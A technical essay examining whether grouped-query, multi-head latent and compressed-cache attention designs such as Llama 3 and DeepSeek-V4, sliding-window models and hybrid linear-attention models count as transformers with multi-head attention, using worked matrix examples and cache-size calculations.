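$$\left(W_1^K \;\; W_2^K\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \left(W_1^V \;\; W_2^V\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 \\ 20 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each head now computes its own keys, which are again 1 and 2, and its own values, which are 10 and 20. The scores, weights and outputs are the same as before, and they would be the same for any other text.

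The general case works in the same way. If head $i$ of a GQA layer belongs to group $g(i)$, define a matrix for every head by copying the group's:

$$\tilde W_i^K = W_{g(i)}^K, \qquad \tilde W_i^V = W_{g(i)}^V$$

With these matrices, the GQA formula becomes the 2017 formula. RoPE doesn't affect this, because the rotation depends only on a token's position, so copies of a key remain equal. Every GQA layer is therefore equivalent to a multi-head layer in which some of the key and value matrices are equal, which is called weight tying. For Llama 3 70B, the tied layer would have 64 key matrices, with eight different matrices each repeated eight times.

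The equivalence runs in one direction only. Suppose the two heads' key matrices were

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first head's key now depends on both numbers in the token vector, and the second head's key depends only on the first number. No single column can produce both keys for every possible text. The average of the columns, $(2, 1)$, matches neither, which illustrates why the models that Ainslie and colleagues converted by averaging needed further training.

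Someone who accepts the weight-tying reply can argue that every head in Llama 3 has its own keys and values. Each head has a key matrix and a value matrix, even though some heads share them, just as each sibling has a mother even though they share her. The 2017 formula puts a subscript on each matrix but doesn't require the matrices to differ.

The text around the formula fits GQA less well. Vaswani and colleagues write that they project the queries, keys and values with "different, learned linear projections", and copies aren't different. Training also adjusts each head's matrices separately in an ordinary multi-head layer. If someone expanded Llama 3's layers to have 64 separate key matrices and continued training, the eight copies in each group would receive different adjustments and begin to diverge at the first step. GQA prevents this because each group has only one key matrix to adjust.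 The expanded layer therefore learns differently from the GQA layer, even though both compute the same function before the additional training.

### Does the reply prove too much?

The reply assumes that any layer that computes the same thing as some multi-head layer is multi-head attention. That principle would make convolution multi-head attention too, because Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that multi-head attention can express any convolutional layer. But the 2017 abstract excludes convolution from the transformer.

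In a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter, the new vector for a pixel is a sum over nine pixels, namely the pixel itself and its eight neighbours. The layer multiplies each of the nine vectors by a matrix that belongs to that position in the filter. To imitate this, Cordonnier and colleagues use nine heads, one for each position. They set the weights that derive queries and keys from the pixels' content to zero, so that the scores depend only on where the pixels are. If $\delta$ is the offset from the current pixel to another pixel and $\Delta_h$ is the offset that head $h$ should look at, the score is

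$$-\alpha \,\lVert \delta - \Delta_h \rVert^2$$

plus a constant that the softmax cancels. The score is highest at the intended offset, and a large $\alpha$ makes the others negligible. In a row of tokens, for instance, a head that should look only at the current token gives it about 98.7% of the weight when $\alpha$ is 5. When $\alpha$ is 46, each neighbour gets about $10^{-20}$. Each head then fetches one pixel, its value and output matrices act as the filter's matrix for that position, and the output projection adds up the nine results.

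If this construction made convolution a kind of multi-head attention, a stack of convolutional layers would contain the part that supposedly sets transformers apart, and the definition would exclude very little.

The overlap also appears in practice. Cordonnier and colleagues trained an image classifier with six attention layers of nine heads each, using scores of the kind above with offsets that started random and were learned during training. In the first few layers, the heads came to attend to a local pattern around the current pixel, similar to a convolutional filter, while heads in deeper layers attended to pixels further away. The model classified 93.8% of the test images correctly, the same as ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, but needed nearly six times as much arithmetic. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) does the reverse, converting trained convolutional layers into self-attention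 layers.

Defenders of the weight-tying reply can point out that rewriting convolution as multi-head attention requires much more than rewriting GQA. GQA only requires copying weights. The number of heads doesn't change, each query is still compared with the same keys, and the result is exact with ordinary finite weights. For convolution, the layer needs a special encoding of relative position and no longer compares content, and the match is exact only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. It also needs one head for each position in the filter, so a 5 × 5 filter takes 25 heads. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) proves lower bounds on the number of heads, so the large number isn't just the result of a clumsy construction. Each head must also be as wide as the layer's whole output. Transformers usually divide the output width among the heads, and a nine-head layer built that way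 could produce only a ninth of the convolution's output channels.

These differences are real, but relying on them changes the argument. The original principle was that computing the same thing as a multi-head layer is enough to count as multi-head attention. The new one also requires the rewriting to preserve the heads and their comparisons of queries with keys. This requirement separates GQA from convolution, and it is more or less the several-heads reading. Someone who wants to call GQA multi-head attention could appeal directly to the comparisons and leave out the copies.

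Special cases are a poor guide to names, because one operation is usually a special case of several others. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) defines an operation that selects and combines a position's neighbours. Measuring nearness by location gives convolution, and measuring it by the dot product of queries and keys gives self-attention, but nobody concludes that transformers are based on nearest-neighbour selection. GQA and multi-head attention are special cases of each other in different senses. Any GQA layer is a multi-head layer in which heads in the same group have equal key and value matrices, and multi-head attention is the GQA design with one query head per group.

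### Weights or descriptions?

MLA makes it hard to decide what a definition should be based on, because the same weights can run in the expanded form, with keys and values for every head, or in the absorbed form, with one entry that all the heads share. If "multi-head" depends on what the program computes, DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head attention while it processes a prompt and multi-query attention while it generates the answer. A term meant to classify architectures can't change between two stages of running the same model.

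Llama 3 has a milder version of the same problem. Hugging Face's helper function creates a separate copy of the keys for every query head, whereas a more efficient program lets the query heads in a group read the same copy from memory. Sharing the copy is much faster and produces the same output.

More surprisingly, the 2017 transformer has a multi-query form too. Without RoPE, absorption works on any multi-head layer. For the token vectors $x_t$ and $x_j$, written as rows, the score in head $i$ before scaling is

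$$\left(x_t W_i^Q\right)\left(x_j W_i^K\right)^{\top} = \left(x_t W_i^Q {W_i^K}^{\top}\right) x_j^{\top}$$

On the right-hand side, the key matrix has become part of the query transformation, and every head compares its transformed query with the same token vector $x_j$. The value matrix can be applied after the averaging, as in MLA. The eight heads of the 2017 base model would then share a single key of 512 numbers, which would also serve as the value. The cache for a self-attention layer would shrink from 1,024 numbers per token to 512, although each comparison would take eight times as many multiplications. So if a layer doesn't count as multi-head attention because it can be run with one shared key, the original transformer doesn't have multi-head attention either.

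Looking at the stored weights instead of the running program doesn't completely settle the question, because the same model can be saved in different formats, and a change of format shouldn't turn it into a transformer. Llama 3's files contain eight key matrices per layer in both the 8B and 405B models, which seems to exclude them under the strict reading. But anyone can save the same models with each shared key matrix copied out for every head that uses it. Leaving RoPE aside, Meng and colleagues' conversion of GQA to MLA also gives every head its own expansion matrix without changing what the layer computes.

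A strict reader still has one good option, which is to classify a model by the matrices that training could adjust. Llama 3 70B had eight key matrices per layer, and no later change of format alters that. DeepSeek-V3 had a separate expansion matrix for each of its 128 heads and a compression matrix that they all shared. This classification is stable, and it matters because the adjustable matrices determine which functions the layer could have learned. However, two models with identical behaviour can be classified differently because of how they were trained. That may be acceptable when defining an architecture, but it is less convenient for a bet that someone has to settle by examining a finished model.

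The several-heads reading avoids most of this trouble because rearranging the multiplication doesn't change the attention weights. Llama 3 70B has 64 sets of attention weights per layer however the program handles the keys, DeepSeek-V3 has 128 in both forms, and the 2017 base model has eight. Tan and colleagues make the related point that sharing keys and values changes only the number of stored representations, and not which tokens a query can reach or how the softmax is applied to them.

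### A transformer with one head

The several-heads reading fits less well when a model has only one head. Vaswani and colleagues trained such a model in 2017, replacing the base model's eight heads with a single full-width head, and it still worked reasonably well. It scored 24.9 BLEU on the development data for English-to-German translation, compared with 25.8 for the base model. In a separate test, reducing the base model from six layers to two lowered the score to 23.7.

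"Attention Is All You Need" calls the use of one head per layer "single-head attention" and lists the model among "variations on the Transformer architecture". If "multi" means more than one, the people who named the transformer accepted a version of it without multi-head attention, and the first premise of the argument about Llama 3 fails by their usage. A table heading is a weak basis for a definition, but the classification seems natural. If someone deleted seven of the eight heads from every layer of a trained transformer, most people would still call it a transformer, though a worse one.

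The strict reading handles the single-head case better, at least on paper, because the 2017 formula sets no minimum number of heads. Shazeer's tables follow the formula rather than the everyday meaning of "multi-head", and use that label for layers with a single head of width 128. He needed a label for models that don't share keys and values between heads, which includes models with only one head.

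For the same reason, he could have labelled those layers "multi-query". With one head, multi-head attention, MQA and GQA are the same design. A strict reader who says that MQA is never multi-head attention has to make an exception for this case. That reader also has to accept that a one-head layer counts as multi-head while Llama 3's layers, with 64 heads, do not.

Weight tying is a bad reason to count a one-head model as having several heads. One head gives the same result as two identical heads that each use the original output matrix with its values halved. If tied heads counted separately, any single-head layer could be said to have any number of heads, and "several" would not exclude any layer.

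A simpler definition requires one or more heads, each with its own attention weights. This covers the 2017 model with eight heads, its one-head variation, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and still excludes convolution. But "multi-head" then adds nothing to the definition of a transformer, which requires only that the model use attention of this kind. Google had already taken this approach in the independent claims of its patent.

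## Does a "key-value cache" identify a transformer?

The key-value cache may seem a more promising way to identify transformers than "multi-head attention". The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the network doesn't have to compute them again. MQA, GQA and MLA all exist to shrink it, and a purely recurrent network doesn't have one. So one could define a transformer as a network that generates text with a key-value cache. We can test this definition against ordinary usage, in which BERT, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are transformers and the state-space model Mamba is not.

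### Transformers that run without a cache

BERT has no key-value cache. Its encoder has no causal mask, so adding a word to the end of a sentence changes the vectors of all the words before it. Cached keys and values would still be correct in the first block but out of date in every later one. A cache would also be of little use, because BERT processes a complete text in one pass.

Decoder-only models don't use a cache in training either, because they compute the keys and values for a whole passage at once. A definition that required a cache would therefore not count Llama 3 as a transformer until someone first used it to generate text.

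Even then, the cache is optional, because a program can process the whole text again for every new token. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with each model, always using the most probable next token. Every model produced the same 30 tokens with and without a cache, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without one. The slowdown would be much greater for long texts.

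The outputs match because the network can recompute everything in the cache. Qasim and colleagues saved the token vectors that enter each layer, recomputed the keys and values from them, and got exactly the same numbers in every layer with full attention.

They had less success with Gemma 3-4B, where 29 of the 34 layers let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens. Their layer-by-layer program ignored these windows, and the model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. The program no longer computed the same function as the model, so its failure doesn't mean that the cache held extra information.

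Rounding can still make the outputs differ, because programs with and without a cache add numbers in different orders. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order can change the sum. In the 16-bit format FP16, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. Adding 1 twice therefore gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding the result to 2,048 gives 2,050.

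Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two methods on three models using 16-bit numbers (FP16), and all 31,500 pairs of outputs diverged within 128 tokens. When they switched to 32-bit numbers, no token changed in 600 test problems per model. The size of the 16-bit effect is unclear, because they report that only about 1% of tokens changed in the 16-bit runs they compared with the 32-bit ones, and Qasim and colleagues saw no changes in a different 16-bit format. Changing the number of chips or the batch size can also alter the rounding, and nobody considers those part of the model.

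### A procedure or a part?

These cases suggest that the cache is part of how people run a model, not part of the model itself. A definition that requires a cache would then classify programs instead of architectures, so the same weights could be a transformer on one computer but not on another.

A more careful definition could require only that a model be able to use a key-value cache. Llama 3 would then count as a transformer even with caching switched off, but BERT still wouldn't. Because the causal mask makes caching possible, this definition would in effect require causal attention, and it would be clearer to state that requirement directly.

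Someone could reply that the cache must be more than a way to save time, because engineers have redesigned the architecture around it. Shazeer proposed MQA to speed up decoding, and DeepSeek says it compresses keys and values in MLA to shrink the cache during inference. Without the cache, it would be hard to explain why anyone accepted the slight loss in quality that usually comes with sharing keys.

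This shows that the cache influenced the design, but not that it is part of the model. English canal boats are narrow because the locks are narrow, but a lock isn't part of a boat. The results of the redesign are visible in the weights without running the model. Llama 3 has eight key matrices per layer whether or not a program caches the keys.

### What DeepSeek's caches hold

The phrase "key-value cache" is also less accurate than it used to be. DeepSeek-V3 caches a latent vector and a short positional key, so it stores no values and only a small part of each key.

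DeepSeek (2026) moved further from the name with DeepSeek-V4, which comes in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion. In V4, one cached entry can stand for many tokens. Each layer first computes a vector $c_j$ of 512 numbers for every token $j$, and then merges the vectors of neighbouring tokens into a single entry:

$$e = \sum_{j \in \text{block}} s_j \odot c_j$$

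The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The weights $s_j$ come from a softmax over the tokens in the block, with a separate set of weights for each of the 512 numbers. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 8). If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 for the first number and 0.5 each for the second, the merged entry is (3, 4). The cache keeps only this entry, and the original two vectors can't be recovered from it.

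Most layers of V4 alternate between two versions of this method:

- **Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA)** keeps one entry for every four tokens, and each entry also includes information from the four tokens before them. A small scoring network, the indexer, then picks the entries that look most relevant to the current query. The query attends only to the best 1,024 in Pro or 512 in Flash.
- **Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA)** keeps one entry for every 128 tokens, and each query attends to all of them.

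For a text of a million tokens, a CSA layer has 250,000 of these entries and an HCA layer has about 7,800. Both kinds of layer also keep an unmerged entry for each of the latest 128 tokens, because recent tokens tend to matter most and a query can't use the merged entry for its own unfinished block.

All the query heads share these entries, as in MQA, and each entry is used as both key and value. This complicates RoPE, which V4 applies to the last 64 numbers of every entry. Rotating the keys causes no problem, but rotating the values makes the output depend on each entry's absolute position. DeepSeek corrects this by rotating the output back through the angle for the query's position, so that only the distance between the query and the entry matters.

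At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of the previous model's, DeepSeek-V3.2, and V4-Flash's is 7%. DeepSeek also puts V4's cache at about 2% of the size of the cache in a common form of GQA, which has eight key-value heads of width 128. The published settings are consistent with this figure. At 2 bytes per number, GQA uses 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. A CSA entry uses 576 bytes, mostly at 1 byte per number, and the indexer's key uses another 64. Four tokens share these 640 bytes, so a CSA layer uses 160 bytes per token. An HCA layer uses only 4.5, so the average over the two kinds of layer is about 82 bytes, or 2% of 4,096.

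DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026), a model with 552 billion parameters, also shares the cache between layers. Its lower 20 layers form an encoder (with a causal mask, unlike BERT) and its upper 20 form a decoder. The model computes the decoder's long-range cache entries from the encoder's final output, and all 20 decoder layers read the same entries. Most tokens of a prompt can therefore skip the decoder, which nearly halves the work of processing the prompt.

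The encoder shares entries too. Its first two layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The other 18 form three groups of six, and the first layer in each group produces entries that the other five reuse. Only four of the model's 40 layers therefore produce long-range entries. Every layer still computes its own queries, and its own entries for the latest 128 tokens.

V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens than V4 does. The encoder keeps one long-range entry for every two tokens, and the decoder keeps one for every token. In a format with about 4 bits per number, an entry takes up 288 bytes and its indexer key another 68. With three sets in the encoder and one in the decoder, the total per token is

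$$\left(3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1\right) \times 356 = 890 \text{ bytes}$$

which is the figure that DeepSeek gives. It is about a quarter of V4-Flash's cache and 437 times smaller than the cache of DeepSeek's first model.

| Model | What the long-range cache holds | Bytes per token | Size for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Eight keys and eight values per token, in every layer | 327,680 | 328 GB |
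| DeepSeek-V3 | One latent vector and one positional key per token, in every layer | 70,272 | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | One entry per 4 or 128 tokens, in 41 of 43 layers | About 3,600 | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | One entry per one or two tokens, from 4 of 40 layers | 890 | 0.9 GB |

(The million-token sizes for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are only for comparison, because DeepSeek extended V3 to 128,000 tokens and Llama 3 handles texts of about the same length.)

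If a transformer must store a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer, Llama 3 qualifies but DeepSeek's recent models don't. This literal reading of "key-value cache" is too narrow, because DeepSeek describes both V4 and V4.1-Flash as transformers and still uses the term "KV cache" for all its recent models.

A looser reading, in which a "key-value cache" is anything a model stores about earlier text, would also include the running state of a recurrent network. Albert Gu, a co-creator of Mamba, writes in Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* that language-model researchers often describe the state of a state-space model as a "type of KV cache". He thinks it would be more accurate to call the KV cache a type of state.

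### A cache that changes the output

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also provides better support for the view that the cache is part of the model. Storing entries in 4 bits rounds them heavily, so DeepSeek imitates the rounding during the later stages of training. The weights adapt to it, which means the cache's format has affected them. However, the rounding is a step in the layer's computation. The training program can apply it without keeping a cache from one step to the next, and so could a program with caching switched off.

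A shortcut in how DeepSeek serves the model is harder to dismiss. When a user returns to a long conversation, the system usually still has the long-range entries but may have deleted the entries for the latest 128 tokens. Each layer's entries depend on a window of 128 tokens in the layer below, so restoring the deleted entries exactly across 20 encoder layers would require reprocessing the last 2,560 tokens. To save computation, DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 and leaves earlier tokens out of their windows.

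The restored entries are approximate, and the error depends on where the stored part of the conversation ended. So even in exact arithmetic, the model can give different outputs with and without stored results. DeepSeek reports that this has a negligible effect on answer quality. It also uses a similar shortcut in the decoder, and imitates that one during training.

For this model, then, it is hard to separate the architecture from the way people run it. People can still run the same weights without the shortcuts, which DeepSeek describes as approximations to an exact calculation. But a shortcut that the model has trained with is arguably part of the design. Still, this is only one model from 2026, and it gives no reason to require BERT or the original transformer to have a cache.

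### Memory that grows with the text

Gu suggests a more promising approach, classifying models by the kind of state they keep while generating text. A transformer's state has an item for every token so far, and the model goes over all of them whenever a new token arrives. A state-space model compresses the whole text so far into a state of fixed size. Gu compares transformers to databases and state-space models to brains. He also suggests that people could have invented attention by starting from the idea of a model that stores its whole context, then deriving the attention formula from that cache.

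On this reading, a transformer is a model whose memory grows with the text and can be searched by content, whether that memory holds keys, values or latent vectors. DeepSeek-V4 still qualifies, because even an HCA layer adds a new entry every 128 tokens and finds entries by comparing queries with them. The search becomes less reliable over long distances. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro's accuracy at finding eight similar items in a long text stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but is 0.59 at a million.

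Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, give a more formal version of the idea. They write the state of a recurrent network (RNN) after token $x_t$ as a table $H_t$ with $g(t)$ rows, and its output as $y_t$:

$$y_t,\, H_t = f(x_t,\, H_{t-1})$$

If $g(t)$ is always 1, this is an ordinary recurrent network. In a decoder-only transformer $g(t) = t$, because each new token adds a row containing its key and value. If the table stops growing at $k$ rows, then $g(t) = \min(t, k)$, and the model needs a rule for which rows to drop.

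So a transformer that generates text is a kind of recurrent network, distinguished by a state whose size has no fixed limit. Oren and colleagues note that their argument applies equally to programs without a cache, which have to keep the text itself because they process every token again at the next step. Mamba can discard the text after processing it. Llama 3 is therefore classified the same way with caching on or off under the growing-memory reading, but not under the literal reading.

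Growing memory makes a real difference to what a model can do. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, studied the task of repeating a string of symbols. If a model's state has a fixed size, it can take only some finite number $|S|$ of different values. The model's answer depends entirely on its state after reading the string, so it can give at most $|S|$ different answers. But there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$ when each symbol is one of $D$ possibilities. For strings chosen at random, the probability of an error is therefore at least

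$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A model with 1,000 bits of state can repeat at most about one in 18 billion strings of 220 random letters, because there are about 18 billion times as many strings as states. Adding parameters or using a cleverer rule for updating the state doesn't raise this limit.

A two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. It finds the previous occurrence of the most recent few symbols and outputs the symbol that came next. After "k q x", for instance, it looks for an earlier "k q x" and repeats whatever followed. This works unless the string being copied contains the same short sequence twice.

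Trained models show the same difference. Jelassi and colleagues gave several models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. When the list had at least 70 entries, a 410-million-parameter transformer did better than a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model. Large Mamba models also did badly at copying texts that could in principle fit in their state, so the theorem doesn't explain the whole gap.

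The order of the information matters too. In another test, small models had to find a short sequence in a string and output what came after it. Models with a fixed state did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the sequence came at the end, but very well when it came at the beginning, because they could then ignore everything that didn't match. A growing memory is most useful when the model doesn't know in advance what it will have to look up. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in shrinking a transformer's cache, since future queries are generally unknown. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) proves that, without strong assumptions about the text, any method of generating text with attention needs memory proportional to the number of tokens.

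Ordinary texts often require less memory than this worst case. Oren and colleagues limited the memory of already trained transformers by dropping the token with the lowest attention score at each step. On a collection of books, models with room for 512 tokens predicted the text almost as well as they did with the full 4,096. Answering questions about scientific papers required more, about half the full memory. A transformer's memory can therefore grow even when most of it adds little benefit.

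### Sliding windows

Sliding-window attention is the hardest case for the growing-memory reading. Each token attends only to the latest $W$ tokens, so a program can delete the keys and values of older ones, and the memory stops growing once the text is longer than the window. Information can still travel further than $W$ tokens, because each layer can pass on what the layer below has gathered. With a window of 128 tokens, it could travel about 5,000 tokens through 40 layers.

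If every layer has a window, the model belongs in the same category as Mamba. Oren and colleagues class it as a recurrent network with a limited state. Jelassi and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their theorem seems to apply, since a fixed number of keys and values with limited precision can have only finitely many states. DeepSeek manages the window entries in V4's cache as if they belonged to a state-space model, because they take a fixed amount of space for each conversation.

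Yet most people would call such a model a transformer, so the growing-memory reading wrongly excludes it. The model uses the same softmax formula and weight matrices, and only the mask is different. For any text shorter than the window, it computes exactly the same thing as a model without one. Vaswani and colleagues planned to try something similar and did not suggest that the result would be a different architecture.

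Defending the reading on the grounds that a very large window is good enough would require a minimum size, and any number would be arbitrary. Ordinary transformers have limits too: DeepSeek-V4 accepts up to a million tokens, so in practice its memory never grows beyond a certain size. Oren and colleagues reply that full-attention models discard nothing and could continue for as long as the computer had room, although they often work badly on texts longer than those in their training. A sliding window does differ in this way, but the difference concerns texts that nobody may ever give the model.

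### Other models and mixed layers

The next table compares the possible readings of a cache-based definition with ordinary usage.

| Model | Stores keys and values for earlier tokens | Stores anything about earlier text | Has a growing memory that it can search | Usually called a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 3, cache on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3, cache off | No | Yes (the text) | Yes | Yes |
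| DeepSeek-V3, V4 and V4.1-Flash | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window in every layer | Yes, for recent tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mamba | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recurrent translator with attention | Arguably | Yes | Yes | No |

The recurrent translator in the last row is older than the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that the best translation models already used attention to connect an encoder to a decoder, and many of these were recurrent networks. Such a model keeps a vector for every word of the source sentence and searches those vectors by content each time it produces a word. Its memory grows with the length of the source, so it meets the growing-memory definition. Their 2017 paper kept the searchable memory and removed the recurrence, so a definition based only on memory doesn't separate the transformer from these earlier models.

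BERT fails in every column because it carries nothing over from one step to the next. While it processes a text, each position can look up any other position by content. Counting that as a searchable memory would make the definition a description of attention, with no connection to a cache.

It is also unclear how many layers need a growing memory. If every layer needs one, Gemma 3-4B doesn't qualify, and neither do the Flash versions of V4 and V4.1, whose first two layers attend only within a window. Requiring one in most layers would still exclude Gemma, which has full attention in 5 of its 34 layers, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has it in 10 of 70.

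Requiring only one such layer fits the memory's behavior better, because the total memory keeps growing if even one layer's does, though more slowly. Once a text is longer than the window, Gemma's cache grows by about 20 KB per token instead of 136 KB. One layer with access to the whole text can also be enough for retrieval. In Jelassi and colleagues' two-layer transformer, some heads attend only to the last few symbols to determine what to search for, while others search the whole string.

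But under this rule, a model made mostly of state-space layers would count as a transformer if it had a single attention layer. Gu reports that dozens of research groups got the best results with roughly three to ten state-space layers for every attention layer. All of these models would count as transformers, but a model that uses softmax attention in every layer would not if each layer's attention were limited to a window.

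## Why almost everyone calls these models transformers

Developers who use GQA or MLA still call their models transformers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a "standard, dense Transformer architecture" with "minor adaptations". DeepSeek writes that V3 is "still within the Transformer" framework. It calls V4.1-Flash, whose layers share compressed cache entries, a "multimodal mixture-of-experts (MoE) Transformer" and counts 40 "causal Transformer layers" in it.

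*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes them as keeping "the established Transformer" architecture. It counts GQA, RoPE, mixture of experts and SwiGLU (a type of feed-forward layer) as part of that architecture, though the 2017 transformer had none of the four. Tan and colleagues also classify designs that share or compress keys and values as softmax attention, not as alternatives to it.

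It is hard to find anyone who refuses to call a model a transformer because it uses GQA or MLA. There is less agreement about hybrid models, which some researchers contrast with "pure transformers". A good explanation of the label should account for this difference.

### Linear attention, state-space models and hybrids

In softmax attention, a token's weight depends on the exponential of the dot product between its key and the current query. Linear attention uses a simpler function, which lets the layer add up the earlier tokens in advance. Let $\varphi$ be a function that turns a query or key into another vector. In the form given by *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

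$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\varphi(q_i)\cdot\varphi(k_j)}{\sum_{l\le i}\varphi(q_i)\cdot\varphi(k_l)}$$

The factor $\varphi(q_i)$ is the same for every earlier token, so the layer can leave it until last:

$$o_i = \frac{S_i\,\varphi(q_i)}{z_i\cdot\varphi(q_i)}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j\le i} v_j\,\varphi(k_j)^{\top}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j\le i}\varphi(k_j)$$

Each new token adds one term to the totals $S_i$ and $z_i$, and the layer can then discard its key and value. Suppose $\varphi$ leaves vectors unchanged, and two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (1, 2) and values 10 and 20. The totals are $S$ = (30, 40) and $z$ = (2, 2). For the query (1, 1), the output is 70/4 = 17.5. Comparing the query with each key separately gives scores of 1 and 3, weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the same output.

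For a head of width $d$, the totals contain $d^2 + d$ numbers, however long the text is. At a width of 128, that is 16,512 numbers, about as many as a softmax head caches for 65 tokens. Linear attention is therefore a kind of recurrent network, as *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy* states in a lemma.

The same rearrangement doesn't work for the softmax. For single numbers $q$ and $k$,

$$\exp(qk) = 1 + qk + \frac{(qk)^2}{2} + \frac{(qk)^3}{6} + \dots$$

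Each term splits into a part from the query and a part from the key, but there are infinitely many terms, so the totals would have to be infinitely large.

Simple totals also never drop anything, so old content interferes with new content in long texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, describe how later designs deal with this. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, leaves out the denominator and updates its state by the rule

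$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t\right)k_t^{\top}$$

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, fades the old state. The faded state returns $\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t$ for the new key, and $\beta_t$ determines how far the layer corrects this towards the new value. In Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang and colleagues developed at Moonshot AI, each feature of the state fades at its own rate.

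State-space models come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Gu, on the Goomba Lab blog, writes them as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

Here $A_t$ determines how the old state $h_{t-1}$ carries over, $B_t$ how the input $x_t$ enters the state, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. In Mamba, the update depends on the current token. $B$, $C$ and $x$ correspond to the key, query and value in linear attention, and Gu notes that one can see Mamba-2 as either a state space model or a linear attention model. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) lists Mamba-3 among "recurrent linear attention architectures".

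A hybrid model mixes layers of these kinds with softmax attention. Kimi Linear repeats a pattern of three KDA layers and one MLA layer. *Chimera* (2026), a diffusion model for visual data, mixes KDA and MLA layers in the same ratio. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) replaces the sliding-window layers of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with Gated DeltaNet. The two Ring-linear models in *Every Attention Matters* (2025) have four or seven linear layers for every softmax layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines Gated DeltaNet with a gated form of attention, according to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026).

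The authors of these papers use different names for such designs:

| Work | Mix of layers | Name for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 KDA to 1 MLA | "hybrid linear attention architecture" |
| *Chimera* | 3 KDA to 1 MLA | "Hybrid Visual Diffusion Transformers" |
| *Olmo Hybrid* | 3 Gated DeltaNet to 1 softmax | "hybrid models", in contrast to "pure transformers" |
| *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy* | Any number of linear layers after each softmax layer | "Hybrid Transformer" |
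| *Provably Shorter Scratchpads* | Gated DeltaNet with attention | "Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders" |

Kimi Linear and *Chimera* have the same mix of layers, but only *Chimera* uses the word "transformers" in its name for the design. The title of *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) treats transformers and hybrids as separate classes.

Descriptions of a single model can differ too. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use KDA and the other 24 use MLA. Moonshot's launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) describes the model as "built on" KDA and doesn't use the word "transformer". A DeepLearning.AI article, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, calls it a "Mixture-of-experts transformer". Moonshot may have seen no need to use the word.

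### The same core computation

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that GQA and MLA keep the central computation of the 2017 design. Each query head still uses a softmax to weight and average entries that represent earlier tokens, whether they are shared keys and values, latent vectors or the merged blocks of DeepSeek-V4. Tan and colleagues similarly define softmax attention as retrieval from a collection of stored units such as "token KVs, latent entries, or summaries".

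This explanation also excludes Mamba, which can't look up individual tokens, and the older recurrent translation models, which only added attention to a recurrent network.

The Olmo models make it possible to test this explanation against the growing-memory criterion. Three of every four layers use sliding-window attention in Olmo 3 and Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid. In both models, those layers have a memory of limited size, while the memory of the remaining quarter grows with the text, so the criterion puts the two models in the same class. Yet *Olmo Hybrid* treats Olmo 3 as a pure transformer and the hybrid model as something else. This distinction seems to be based on how the layers compute their output rather than how much they store.

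The core-computation explanation also accounts for the dispute over hybrids. Only a quarter of Kimi Linear's layers perform the characteristic computation, and the explanation doesn't specify how many must. *Every Attention Matters* describes a range of designs in which one softmax layer follows every $M$ linear layers. With $M = 0$ every layer uses softmax attention, and with $M = 7$ an eighth of them do, but there is no obvious value in between at which the model stops being a transformer.

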